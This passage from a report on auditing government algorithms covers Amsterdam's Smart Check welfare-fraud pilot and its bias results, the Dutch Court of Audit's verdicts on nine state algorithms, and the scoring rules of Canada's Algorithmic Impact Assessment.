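Reweighting at first nearly equalised the wrongful-flag rates of Western and non-Western applicants. But the city corrected only for nationality and left the bias against men as it was. The existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Outsiders found this, because the city's own analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (2023) gives further reason for caution. In tests on two standard datasets, one on income and one on reoffending, the benefit of reweighting varied with the type of model,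 the characteristic and the fairness measure.

### The pilot

In internal tests, the corrected model appeared to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, and the city then piloted it on real applicants. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications.

The city had built Smart Check to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals.

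The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable. It describes a final evaluation in which the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they published the totals behind it, which the city's own staff had computed. But nobody has a reliable comparison of the two methods. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the two methods did not judge the same applications, whereas according to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application at the same time.

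The excessive flagging was probably the easier fault to fix. Lighthouse Reports thinks that the threshold was too low and that the city could simply have raised it. A threshold that is too low is to be expected in a model trained on records in which half the cases were problems.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the 2023 applicants may have differed from earlier ones. Oddly, the model also now wrongly flagged the same groups as the caseworkers had. In both cases, investigators decided whether a flag was wrong. If they were more inclined to find fault with migrants, they would confirm more flags on migrants and dismiss more on Dutch people, and any screening method would seem biased against the Dutch. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the city's bias tests could not have detected it, because the city assumed the investigators'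 conclusions were correct.

The journalists' audit also found a reproducibility problem. When the city reran parts of its analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions were broadly the same, but even this well-documented project fell short on reproducibility, which the EU's 2019 guidelines list under technical robustness.

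### How much 1,600 applications can show

Whether "22 per cent more likely" is good evidence of bias depends on how many people it refers to. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. The rates are 10 and 12.25 per cent, a gap of 2.25 percentage points. The usual margin of error for such a gap is

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

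where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ the sizes of the groups. Here it comes to about 3.1 points. The true gap could therefore plausibly lie anywhere between 5.3 points against women and 0.8 points against men, and the model might not be biased by sex at all. If it had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women instead, women would again be 22 per cent more likely to receive a wrongful flag, but the plausible range would run from 2 to 11 points and chance would be a poor explanation.

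The number of comparisons adds to the uncertainty. The journalists' data covered eight characteristics, including three age limits and two kinds of parenthood. With eight independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, a perfectly fair model would fail at least one about a third of the time. These characteristics overlap, so the actual figure would differ.

Bias is even harder to measure in small groups. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Dividing 1,600 people by sex, migration background and four districts leaves an average of 100 in each group. If the model wrongly flagged ten people in a group of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 4 to 16 per cent.

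Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test for about another 12 months. If the first 1,600 applications took four months, another year would have brought the total to 6,400 and halved the margin of error. In the first example above, that would have been enough to tell bias from chance. The extra testing would also have meant another year of investigations based on a model that the team suspected of discriminating.

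### Was measured bias better than unmeasured bias?

De Koning argued for continuing because the city had a system it could test and adjust. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city executive's reply to its audit office about algorithms in general, makes the same case. The executive wrote that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker, and that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct.

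This is a strong argument for measuring, but it does not establish that the algorithm would be fairer than the caseworkers. The first version of Smart Check was more biased against vulnerable groups than they were. People also did better than the algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores families reported for possible child maltreatment. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) cites an analysis by Cheng and colleagues in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between Black and white children in decisions to investigate, and workers reduced it to 9 per cent.

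De Zwart thought the project had a flaw that no adjustment could fix. He acknowledged that the city had used every responsible-AI tool, but said it had still continued with something "fundamentally a bad idea". He questioned whether a government may judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour, and suggested an algorithm to find residents who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, takes a middle position and would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions.

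### The recipients who said no

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. In March 2022, two months before the first bias test, it advised the city to stop. It considered some of the variables, including year of birth, discriminatory and objected to the use of algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. It also argued that processing every applicant's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

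One weakness in the argument from proportionality is that caseworkers already read every application, so the algorithm would not have made the city look at anyone it would otherwise have ignored. Smart Check also searched for all incorrect applications, whether they resulted from fraud or honest mistakes. But the council was right that the city needed to show a substantial benefit before scoring everyone, and the city had only a projection at that point.

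The development team removed potentially discriminatory variables, including age, took more care with personal data, and continued the project. In *Slimme Check*, Goelzer (2024) calls the council's contribution "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, and Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role. Both descriptions fit the changes to the variables but poorly fit the council's main advice, which was to end the project. The city treated this as advice on how to improve it.

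The city at least recorded the objection. In the official documents on the Allegheny tool, *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* found no sign that officials had received, considered or rejected the views of affected families. Amsterdam's welfare recipients got an answer about the variables, and anyone can now compare their requests with what the city did.

De Koning doubted that the council would ever have approved, because the group had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. But such distrust is common among people on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which benefit recipients rejected AI in welfare decisions significantly more often than others did. People who were not on benefits overestimated how far recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them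 for accurate guesses. The right to appeal to a human made little difference. Officials and councillors are likely to underestimate recipients' distrust unless they ask about it, although that distrust does not prove that a system is bad.

An advisory council has no veto, and there is a democratic case for leaving the decision about a policy's purpose to elected politicians. But Amsterdam's city council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing them rather than asking them to decide.

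### What stopped it

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project, officially over fairness. He had required that Smart Check avoid unintended discrimination, and his officials could not say with certainty that it did. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm proved heavily biased. The council backed his decision on 17 April 2024.

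Performance probably mattered as well as fairness. Fairness alone is an unsatisfactory explanation, because no pilot could have provided certainty and the caseworkers would have failed the same condition. If the model had halved the number of investigations, the alderman could have weighed that benefit against an uncertain risk of discrimination. De Zwart had made this connection earlier that month, when he advised the city to stop because the algorithm risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was useful enough to justify the risk. This proportionality argument needs evidence on both performance and fairness.

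It was easier to stop the project because one person had to consider all three questions. Separate offices could each have found a reason to continue, since the engineers could have raised the threshold, the analysts could have reweighted the data again, and the privacy officials had already given their approval. Only someone who saw all the results could ask whether the system was still worth having. Responsibility was also clear, because Groot Wassink announced the decision himself and had to defend it before elected councillors.

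The same arrangement had allowed the project to proceed half a year earlier. The corrected model had passed its bias test and seemed more accurate than caseworkers, so the only remaining objection was to the system's purpose, and that didn't stop the project. The recipients' concerns carried weight only after the pilot had gone badly. If it had gone well, Amsterdam might be using Smart Check today despite the same objection.

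IJmker worried that the many protocols had obscured questions the city council had never settled, such as when profiling is justified and what counts as bias. The city's audit office had raised a similar point in its autumn 2023 report. It recommended that the executive itself make decisions about the fairness of algorithms, and that it discuss with the city council how much certainty to demand about bias. The city accepted both recommendations on 10 October, about six weeks before the project ended.

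The public record of the outcome is poor. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use, but still states that the model selects applications better than staff do and treats almost all groups more equally. It does not mention the pilot results, so a resident who relied on the register would not learn why the city gave up the system.

### Back to the caseworkers

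The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It then returned to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysts had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this the difficult part of the decision, because many of de Zwart's criticisms also apply to caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always argued this. The council can no longer do so because the city repealed the regulation that established it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

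In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, the City of Amsterdam set out how it prevents bias in welfare decisions. A second employee checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask applicants about their religion or origin. The letter also mentions 301 complaints in three years about how staff had treated people. All of this may help, but none of it measures whether caseworkers wrongly flag some groups more often than others, a comparison the city had made for Smart Check. The draft contains a note to add a reference, if possible, to an analysis that followed the pilot. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

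## The Netherlands Court of Audit: nine algorithms and a verdict for each

In May 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published a verdict on each of nine algorithms that national bodies used every day. It had assessed them all using the same questions, and three passed.

### Why a state auditor took up algorithms

The Court of Audit is an independent body that audits the national government and reports to parliament. It is not a court of law. Every year it checks whether policies had the intended results, whether the ministries are well run, and whether they collected and spent money according to the rules. It can also examine bodies outside the ministries that perform public tasks, such as the police. Like its British counterpart, it leaves it to politicians to judge the merits of a policy.

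The Court of Audit's interest in algorithms grew while two affairs were damaging public trust in them. In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many repay their whole allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, its benefits office used a risk model that took nationality into account to choose which applications staff should check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found this discriminatory, and Amnesty International called it racial profiling, according to DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). The office switched the model off in July 2020, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

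However, the model only selected whom to check. The ruinous repayments came from a reading of the benefits law under which a parent who had made a small mistake could have to repay the full benefit. A parliamentary inquiry found that the country's highest administrative court had approved this reading for years despite knowing the consequences, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). The inquiry also blamed parliament for passing poor laws and not correcting them. An audit of the algorithm could have found the nationality variable, but it would not have changed the repayment rule.

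The other affair concerned System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined personal data from several public bodies to pick out people who might be committing tax or benefit fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government immediately stopped using the system. The judges could not check how the risk model worked because the government had not disclosed it. State auditors can demand documents that a citizen who goes to court may never see, so they had an obvious role in checking such systems.

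### Sixty-three questions and no ethics chapter

The Netherlands Court of Audit began by publishing a framework of audit questions in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The report also included a survey in which ministries submitted 86 algorithms. Almost no ministry had a complete list of the algorithms it used.

The framework has 63 questions. Eight concern governance, such as who is responsible for the algorithm and what a supplier has agreed to. Another 24 concern the model and its data, and 15 concern privacy. The last 16 concern IT general controls, which are basic measures for controlling who can open or change a system, recording changes, and keeping back-ups.

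Ethics is officially a fifth perspective, but it has no questions of its own. The auditors linked most of the 63 questions to numbered ethical principles, grouped under human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability and transparency. They took most of these principles from the EU's 2019 guidelines. They spread ethics over a mostly technical and administrative list, while the EU experts had put robustness on an ethics list. This produced some odd results, such as an ethical principle that the algorithm "always does what it is supposed to do" and a link between another principle and a question about password quality.

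The advantage of this arrangement is that fairness becomes a question about particular data that somebody in the organisation has to answer, rather than a general statement of good intentions at the end. But a concern about values can easily be lost if it doesn't fit under the other four headings. For example, the auditors ask whether an algorithm has a clearly defined purpose but not whether that purpose is good, so Robodebt would have passed that question. The framework does include a question about whether the organisation processes the data to carry out a statutory task, but this concerns the use of data and might not have revealed Robodebt's legal defect.

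Three of the questions show what the auditors were looking for.

| Question | Risk behind it | Evidence | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which checks compare input with output? | People drop out of the process unnoticed, or get wrong results | A comparison of the records that went in with those that came out | The organisation has made the comparison; a lack of error messages is not enough |
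| Are there safeguards against bias in the model and data? | Results are systematically wrong for some groups | A comparison of results between groups | The organisation checks regularly and deals with what it finds |
| Do access rights change when an employee leaves or moves to another job? | Someone without authority alters the algorithm or its data | Records of who has access and why | Only people who need access have it |

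For each risk, the organisation had to explain how it limited the risk and supply documents as proof. At least two auditors rated each control as effective, partly effective or not effective. The organisation could comment and send more evidence, after which the auditors rated the control again. The whole team then compared the results across algorithms.

The auditors then estimated the remaining risk. If a control was ineffective, they assumed the risk was high, but they could lower the rating to medium or low because of the context or other precautions. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any of the most important points.

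This method assesses how well an organisation controls its algorithm rather than directly testing whether the algorithm works. The auditors could look at the models and explain roughly how most of them worked, but they based their ratings on documents and interviews. The justice inspectorate, by contrast, compared OxRec's code with its published formulas. An organisation with excellent records might pass the Court of Audit's examination despite a serious programming error that nobody had noticed. An organisation might also fail because it wrote little down, even if it had tested its software carefully.

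### The nine algorithms and their results

For *Algoritmes getoetst* ("Algorithms tested", 2022), the Algemene Rekenkamer chose nine algorithms that greatly affected people or businesses and seemed likely to have problems. The auditors also wanted a mix of simple and complex techniques from different areas of government, and each algorithm had to be in use. They had originally selected the risk model from the benefits scandal, but it was not in use, so they examined the benefits office's rules for rent allowance instead.

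Seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, such as decision trees that apply the conditions in a law. The other two, the passport photo software and the police's crime forecasting system, were complex, and neither made decisions automatically.

The table gives the main shortcomings behind each verdict. A dash means the auditors cited no shortcoming under that heading as a reason for failing the algorithm.

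| Algorithm | Governance | Model and data | Privacy | IT controls | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive | – | – | – | – | Pass |
| Addresses for traffic fines | – | – | – | – | Pass |
| Signals about welfare payments | – | – | – | – | Pass |
| State pension applications | – | – | – | Unclear who had access | Fail |
| Rent allowance | – | – | – | Unclear who had access | Fail |
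| Covid support for businesses | – | – | – | Unclear who had access | Fail |
| Search for earlier registrations of migrants | Weak agreements on outsourced work | Bias not ruled out | – | No proof that controls worked | Fail |
| Quality of passport photos | Weak agreements with supplier | Agency did not know which characteristics the software used | No impact assessment | No proof that controls worked | Fail |
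| Police crime forecasts | Reviews poorly documented | No check for bias | No impact assessment; unnecessary data collected | Unclear who had access | Fail |

All six algorithms that failed had poor IT controls, and none of the three that passed did. The auditors would probably have reached the same nine verdicts if they had looked only at who could open or change the software. They made some of their most important findings on bias and privacy, but those findings do not seem to have changed any verdict.

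### One pass and three failures

When a camera photographs a speeding car, the Dutch fine collection agency uses an algorithm to match the number plate to a name and address. The data come from the vehicle registration authority, which has a written agreement with the agency about the quality of its service. The agency regularly monitors availability, performance and disruptions, and controls who can change the system. Validity is easy to achieve here because Dutch law holds the registered keeper liable for such fines, so the algorithm only has to find that person.

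The Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions, failed mainly for technical reasons. Its algorithm applies legal rules about how long someone has lived or worked in the Netherlands. The bank could not show that only employees who needed to could access the algorithm and data or change the rules. The auditors did not report any misuse of this access. The bank replied that it had other procedures for managing changes, that the framework suited self-learning systems better than simple rules, and that an official reviewed every refusal. That review protects people the algorithm would turn away, but not a pensioner who receives too little because someone has changed a rule.

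The police failed largely over bias and privacy. Their Crime Anticipation System (CAS) used past crime and the characteristics of each area to forecast where burglaries, street robberies and other offences were likely. The police had not checked whether heavier patrols in some neighbourhoods had skewed the crime records. They had also collected nationality data that the calculation did not use, and had never carried out a data protection impact assessment.

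They disputed the verdict, arguing that CAS made forecasts about areas and took no decisions about individuals, so it did not belong in the same category as an algorithm that awards benefits. This is a fair point about severity, and the auditors' method allows context to lower a risk. But a forecast also affects the people who live in an area if it brings more patrols and stops. In Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a set of government answers to parliament, ministers added that the crime data came mainly from reports by the public. That reduces the problem for burglary, which victims usually report. It helps less with drug dealing, another offence that CAS covered, because much of it enters the records only when officers look for it.

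The police also objected that the auditors had applied the general data protection law instead of the separate law on police data. They were right that the separate law governs their work, but it also requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing. The police had decided that CAS was low-risk and so did not need one. An organisation that decides this without an assessment has little evidence for its decision. The police have since stopped using CAS, according to NL Times (2024).

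The passport photo software best shows why technical and ethical matters should be examined together. It checks, among other things, whether the head is centred and the eyes are level. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced the software's development and management without clear agreements about the algorithm, so it could not verify that the software worked properly or tell whether it rejected photos of some groups more often. Separate technical and ethics teams would each have found one of these problems, but both came from the same contract, and the same office could fix them.

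### What "3 of 9" leaves out

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The auditors had deliberately chosen risky algorithms, and warned that the results did not support general conclusions about the government or even about the organisations concerned.

The sentence also groups the pension bank with the police, although the bank needed to tidy up its access rights and the police needed to find out whether their forecasts were skewed against certain neighbourhoods. A table in the full report shows the difference by rating each algorithm on 12 points under four headings. However, it uses one colour for both medium and high remaining risk, although an algorithm failed only if the risk was high. It also has no row for ethics, and the auditors' findings on fairness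 are mostly under "data and model".

A single verdict for each algorithm also hides partial success. Ministers told parliament that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's precautions effective, and that many of the others existed but were poorly documented. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which used a risk model for Covid support, pointed out that it had received full marks for governance and for model and data.

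An agency could also have its algorithm under control, and pass the audit, without anyone knowing how often the algorithm was right. The Benefits Intelligence Agency compares government files and sends municipalities a signal when something about a welfare payment looks wrong. A few months after it passed, ministers admitted that they had no figures on how often municipalities followed up the signals or on whether the signals were correct. The Enterprise Agency received full marks, but the auditors noted that it had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. They concluded that nobody knew whether the agency had approved and rejected the right applications.

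### Who had to respond

Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, answered for the government. She asked senior IT and privacy officials whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed the problems. They said yes in all six cases, and the organisations' explanations are attached to the Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022). These officials knew the systems well, but they worked for the organisations or their ministries, so their judgment was not independent.

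The identity data office carried out the missing impact assessment and set requirements for its supplier. The Enterprise Agency argued that switching off its model would leave businesses waiting for support in a crisis. The benefits office signed an agreement to accept the risk. It said its general IT environment already provided access controls and back-ups, but the auditors had criticised this type of answer as too generic. The police and the migration directorate saw no reason to stop using their algorithms.

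The auditors called the last two replies worrying and urged the responsible minister to intervene. Van Huffelen could coordinate, but the police and the migration directorate came under the justice ministry. In October 2022 the justice minister denied that the police had been reluctant and said the police were looking for further measures on every point the auditors had raised. The state secretary for justice still questioned why the auditors considered a simple search function risky, but promised an impact analysis. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, tabled a motion on access to government data that cited the poor controls in six of the nine algorithms.

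The audit was therefore fairly effective at making someone act. Each verdict applied to a named organisation under a named ministry, which had to explain itself in writing. The four general recommendations were weaker because they were addressed to the whole cabinet. The auditors could not order anyone to switch off an algorithm, and they warned that doing so has drawbacks too. When the benefits office stopped using its old risk model, it needed more staff to find incorrect applications.

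### From nine algorithms to 433 systems

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) published *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, a survey of how widely the government used AI, which its detailed audit of nine algorithms could not show. The auditors thought parliament could not steer the use of AI without knowing where it was used. According to the Court's English summary, 70 organisations reported 433 systems that they were using, were testing or had abandoned. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5 per cent of the systems were in the public Algorithm Register.

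The figure of 5 per cent is less serious than it sounds, because the government did not require organisations to register every system, 167 of the systems were still experiments, and about two-thirds of all systems mainly improved internal work, for example by turning speech into text. A more serious problem is that organisations did not know whether 35 per cent of the systems in use met expectations. In some cases they had never set a goal to measure them against. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports 120 systems in regular use, so 35 per cent would be about 42 systems.

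The survey also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, because European law would impose extra requirements on high-risk ones. A low-risk label can become the reason for not doing an assessment, as it did in the police's defence of CAS two years earlier. The survey relied on self-reporting, so it could not correct such classifications. It also left out military and intelligence systems and employees' informal use of programs such as ChatGPT.

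### The police again, in 2026

In 2026 the auditors returned to the police and examined iTrechter ("iFunnel"), which analyses data from sensors such as cameras that read number plates. The police write profiles of suspicious behaviour, and the software reports a "hit" when a vehicle matches one. Officers on the motorways then decide whether to stop the vehicle, and they need more than a single hit to justify using police powers. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) covers 48 risks and concludes that the police controlled most of them well or partly.

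Some of the precautions were better than those for CAS. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile in advance and consider its ethical aspects, and no profile may run for longer than a year. But the police had again not carried out the data protection assessment the law required. For some profiles they had not properly explained why they needed the data, and their standard form had no question about indirect discrimination. The software was also so old that it might fail beyond repair, and the police had been planning for five years to replace it.

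The police team that the auditors studied did not track what happened after a hit, so it could not say how many hits officers followed up or how many of those stops uncovered a crime. This is a problem for both validity and fairness, because without these records nobody can tell whether a profile finds criminals or compare how often it leads officers to stop innocent people from different groups.

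The auditors presented these results differently from those of 2022, separating medium from high remaining risk and giving iTrechter no overall pass or fail. The results are harder to sum up in a headline, but they show that the police manage the profiles fairly carefully, neglect a legal duty and depend on failing software.

### Can one team judge both code and values?

The Dutch auditors avoided some of the difficulty by basing their framework on existing law and standards, including data protection law and an international standard for information security, rather than on their own values. When the police and others rejected their conclusions, the auditors could answer that the government had already accepted these rules. They could also check whether an agency had tested for discrimination without having to decide what a just society looks like. But the audit has the same gaps as the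 rules, so it gives little help with a harmful practice that no existing rule forbids.

The work still needs several professions. IT auditors routinely check access rights, but a statistician has to judge whether a comparison between groups is meaningful, and the dispute over police data shows why the team also needs a lawyer. In *Auditer l'IA*, a December review of the book *Auditing AI*, Guillaud (2026) notes that the book's 11 authors include computer scientists, a historian, a sociologist, a journalist and an activist. They reduce the auditor's task to asking whether a system works and whether it is fair. Guillaud accepts that audits are the best method available, but warns that they may lose their effectiveness if they become the only means of regulating AI.

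The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom first published a joint guide, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, in 2020. It also treats fairness and performance together, but concentrates on machine learning and follows a model from its data and development to its daily use. Auditors using the guide should be able to examine code and reproduce parts of a model's development where necessary. This approach would suit a system like OxRec or Smart Check. The Dutch framework is broader and requires less technical skill, which makes sense when seven of the nine algorithms are simple rules or file comparisons.

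Auditors need access to data as well as skill. In their 2021 trial of the framework, the auditors examined an algorithm whose owner had not stored the data, in order to comply with privacy law. They could confirm that the algorithm respected privacy, but without the data they could not check whether it was fair. They suggested changing the law for complex algorithms.

Privacy law can prevent auditors from obtaining data on ethnicity or similar characteristics, but statistics may partly solve this problem. Holstege et al. (2025) worked with the Dutch student finance agency to audit an algorithm that had given students risk scores between 2012 and 2023. Their audit covered more than 250,000 students and tested a method that doesn't need data on these characteristics. The method sorts people with similar features into clusters and looks for clusters that the algorithm treated differently. An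 auditor who finds such a cluster still has to work out who is in it and whether the agency had a good reason for the difference, which again takes both a statistician and someone who knows the law.

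## Canada's impact assessment: one score for both kinds of risk

Canada's federal departments have to assess their own systems before launch, whereas the Dutch auditors examined algorithms that agencies were already using. The departments fill in a questionnaire that converts their answers into points. Questions about data, software, rights and appeals all count towards one score, which determines how many safeguards the department must provide.

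The obligation comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which departments have had to follow since April 2020. The Treasury Board is the committee of ministers that oversees federal spending and administration. The directive covers systems that make, or help an official make, decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. It applies to fixed rules as well as machine learning, so Robodebt's division by 26 would have fallen under it.

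A senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, is responsible for each system. Before launch, that official must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results, which place the system at one of four impact levels. The Treasury Board can penalise departments and individuals who do not comply.

### From answers to a level

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risks and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department does to limit those risks. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the maximum score for each area.

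| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The raw impact score is the sum of the risk points. If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum (62 of the 77 points), the tool deducts 15 per cent of the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25 per cent is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 is Level III (high), and above 75 is Level IV (very high).

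Suppose that the hypothetical housing agency is Canadian and its software has a raw score of 91, or 54 per cent of the maximum. With 61 mitigation points, the system is at Level III, but one more point triggers a 15 per cent deduction, which reduces the score to 91 × 0.85 = 77.35, or 46 per cent, and puts the system at Level II. Another 15 mitigation points would not reduce the score further. The deduction cannot lower a system by more than one level, and a system with a raw score above about 59 per cent stays at Level III or higher however many mitigation points it earns.

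The next table uses the directive's 2023 text to compare the duties at the two levels. The secretariat revised the directive in 2025 but kept the four levels.

| Duty | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | One qualified expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Same |
| Explanation | Reasons with every refusal of a benefit or service | Same |
| Human involvement | None required | Human intervention at specific points, and a human makes the final decision |
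| Approval to operate | None required | The deputy head, the department's most senior official |
| Public notice | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation about the system |
| Staff training | Documentation | Documentation and courses |
| Plans for an outage | None required | Recovery and continuity plans |

The deduction therefore leaves peer review and explanations unchanged but removes the human decision and the deputy head's approval, two of the strongest safeguards. The housing agency could let its software suspend 500 households a month by itself at Level II but not at Level III, and in the example a single mitigation point determines which level applies.

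### What earns points

Published assessments list the points for each answer. The values below come from assessments that used the previous questionnaire. It had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, according to an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its maximum scores were 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation.

| Concern | Question | Points |
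|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Does the system connect to other IT systems? | Yes: 4 risk |
| Robustness | Does it use data from several sources? | Yes: 4 risk |
| Robustness | Is there a process for dealing with outdated or unreliable data? | Yes: 2 mitigation |
| Robustness and rights | Is there a process for testing data for bias and other unexpected outcomes? | Yes: 2 mitigation |
| Rights | How will the decision affect people's rights or freedoms? | Little or no impact: 1 risk |
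| Rights | Are clients particularly vulnerable? | Yes: 3 risk |
| Process | Can clients challenge the decision? | Yes: 2 mitigation |
| Process | Does the department log changes to the model? | Yes: 2 mitigation |

The Government of Canada publishes the tool's code, in which each answer's label ends with its weight, so "item1-3" is worth three points. Outsiders can therefore check the arithmetic, but a department can also work out in advance which answers would lower its system's impact level.

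The secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because departments get no credit for safeguards they cannot confirm. But on risk questions, a department can get a lower score if it does not find out the answer.

The assessment also treats legality as something to score. The previous questionnaire gave two risk points to a project that needed new policy authority, and the current wording is "policy or legal authority". Officials who knew that Robodebt needed new legislation could have answered yes, added a couple of points and continued with the project. The directive separately requires departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage, but the Australian officials had done that too.

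### Can data testing offset effects on rights?

Points for data testing can offset points for effects on rights, but only indirectly, because the tool never subtracts the mitigation score from the raw score. Every mitigation point counts equally towards the required 62, and a department can miss up to 15 of them. Consultations are worth 10 in total, so a department that consulted nobody could still qualify if it missed no more than 5 other points.

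The deduction then applies to all the risk points, whatever they were for. If 20 of the housing software's 91 points came from its effects on rights and equality, good data tests and audit logs could help to remove three of them, even though the suspensions would affect households as before.

Low risk in one area can also offset high risk in another. The decision and impact areas have a combined maximum of 60 points, or 36 per cent of the total, so a system that scored the maximum in both and nothing elsewhere would be at Level II. No real system would score nothing elsewhere, since almost any system that seriously affects people's rights also uses personal data, but a system with the maximum in both areas would still need roughly 27 points from the others to reach Level III. The scoring rule does not set a minimum level for systems with a very high impact on rights.

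### A pay assistant at Level II

Phoenix, a payroll system that Canada introduced in 2016, has paid many public servants too much, too little or nothing, and left a large backlog of cases. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department responsible for payroll, developed an AI assistant to help clear the backlog. The assistant compares an employee's records with the pay rules and recommends what to do, and a compensation agent makes the decision. Its first cases were more than a year old and concerned employees who had temporarily filled a higher position.

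Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* gives the prototype a raw score of 54. Eight points are for the project itself, including three for intense public scrutiny and three for having vulnerable clients. Another 15 are for the system's role in decisions and its effects, and the remaining 31 are for data. The prototype received four points each for using several sources, connecting to other IT systems, taking input from a networked device and analysing images.

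The four questions about rights, equality, health and economic interests together added only five points. Two of those points were for a benefit. The department reported a moderate impact on health because the assistant would spare its agents tedious work and reduce their stress. It rated the impact on economic interests as little or none, although an agent who followed a bad recommendation could get somebody's salary wrong. The department argues that agents check every recommendation and can correct mistakes later.

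The mitigation score was 37, and the threshold was 80 per cent of 46, or 36.8. The department reached the threshold without planning a process for employees to challenge a decision, which would have earned two more points. Without the one point it received for promising to publish its bias-testing process, it would have fallen short. The deduction reduced the impact score from 54 to 46, but the level stayed the same because both scores are in the range for Level II.

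A work-permit system run by the immigration department missed the same deduction because its mitigation score of 35 was two points too low (IRCC, 2023). Its raw score of 52 was lower than the other system's, but its final score was higher. Both systems were at Level II, so this had no practical effect, but anyone ranking federal systems by their published scores would put these two in the wrong order.

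Many of the pay assistant's mitigation points were for things the department said it would do, because the project was still in the design phase. Departments have to repeat the assessment before launch to confirm that it describes what they built. In a later version, Public Services and Procurement Canada replaced the prototype's synthetic data with real records, but the raw score was still 54. The first assessment had already counted personal information as an input, which helps explain why the score didn't change.

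### Unemployment claims at Level I

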